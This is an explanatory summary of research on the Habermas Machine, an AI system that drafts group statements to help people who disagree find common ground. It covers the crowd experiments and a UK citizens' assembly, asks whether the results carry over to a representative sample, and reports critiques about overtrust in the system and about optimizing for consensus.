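In related work, researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether a model trained on online participants' judgments also works for a sample of the public. Their system, the Habermas Machine, helps people who disagree about a political question find a statement they can all support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, most of them from a crowdsourcing platform (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

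Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts many possible group statements. A reward model trained on earlier participants' rankings uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in an election. Participants rank the leading statements themselves, criticize the winner, and vote on revised versions.

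The researchers compared the system with people by recruiting 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. Mediators earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine wrote longer statements, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were trained for the task but weren't professionals.

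In three further sets of crowd participants, discussion through the system also brought groups closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so an 80 to 20 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average with discussion, but it didn't rise among people who only read and rated one another's opinions.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people. A non-profit had chosen them to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Over three weekly sessions, they discussed nine questions on topics including immigration, Brexit and the minimum wage. They endorsed the group statements about as strongly as the crowd participants had, and their agreement rose in the same way.

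The level of endorsement and the effect of discussion therefore carried over from the crowd to a more representative sample. It is less certain that the machine's advantage over human mediators carried over, because the assembly appears to have used only the machine. People willing to attend three sessions may also be more open to compromise than others of the same age and background.

The Habermas Machine's design probably made it easier for the results to carry over. An ordinary reward model gives each reply one score, so a young crowd pulls that score towards what young people like. The Habermas Machine's reward model starts from each participant's own opinion, so the crowd doesn't need to hold the same mix of opinions as the public, as long as people with similar opinions like similar statements in both groups. The assembly's members also voted on the statements, which could correct some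 of the model's mistakes. A chatbot that answers one user at a time usually has neither advantage.

The experiment concerns the sampling question more than the values question, since nobody measured how generous the participants were.

Follow-up work has mostly discussed the system rather than retested it. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) review the earlier findings and consider how to make such systems fair for much larger groups. *Habermolt* (2026) extends the idea by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which saves participants time but makes the outcome depend on how accurately each representative reflects its person's views. A search found no independent replication of the 2024 results.

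Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was more objective than it is, according to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the research group MINT. Participants knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. If they took this as a sign of impartiality, their trust could have raised endorsement in both the crowd and the assembly, so the match between the two wouldn't reveal the effect.

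*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes an argument by Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Everyone in a group discussing the inheritance might endorse a statement that family members should treat one another fairly, but still disagree about whether the brother should get any money.
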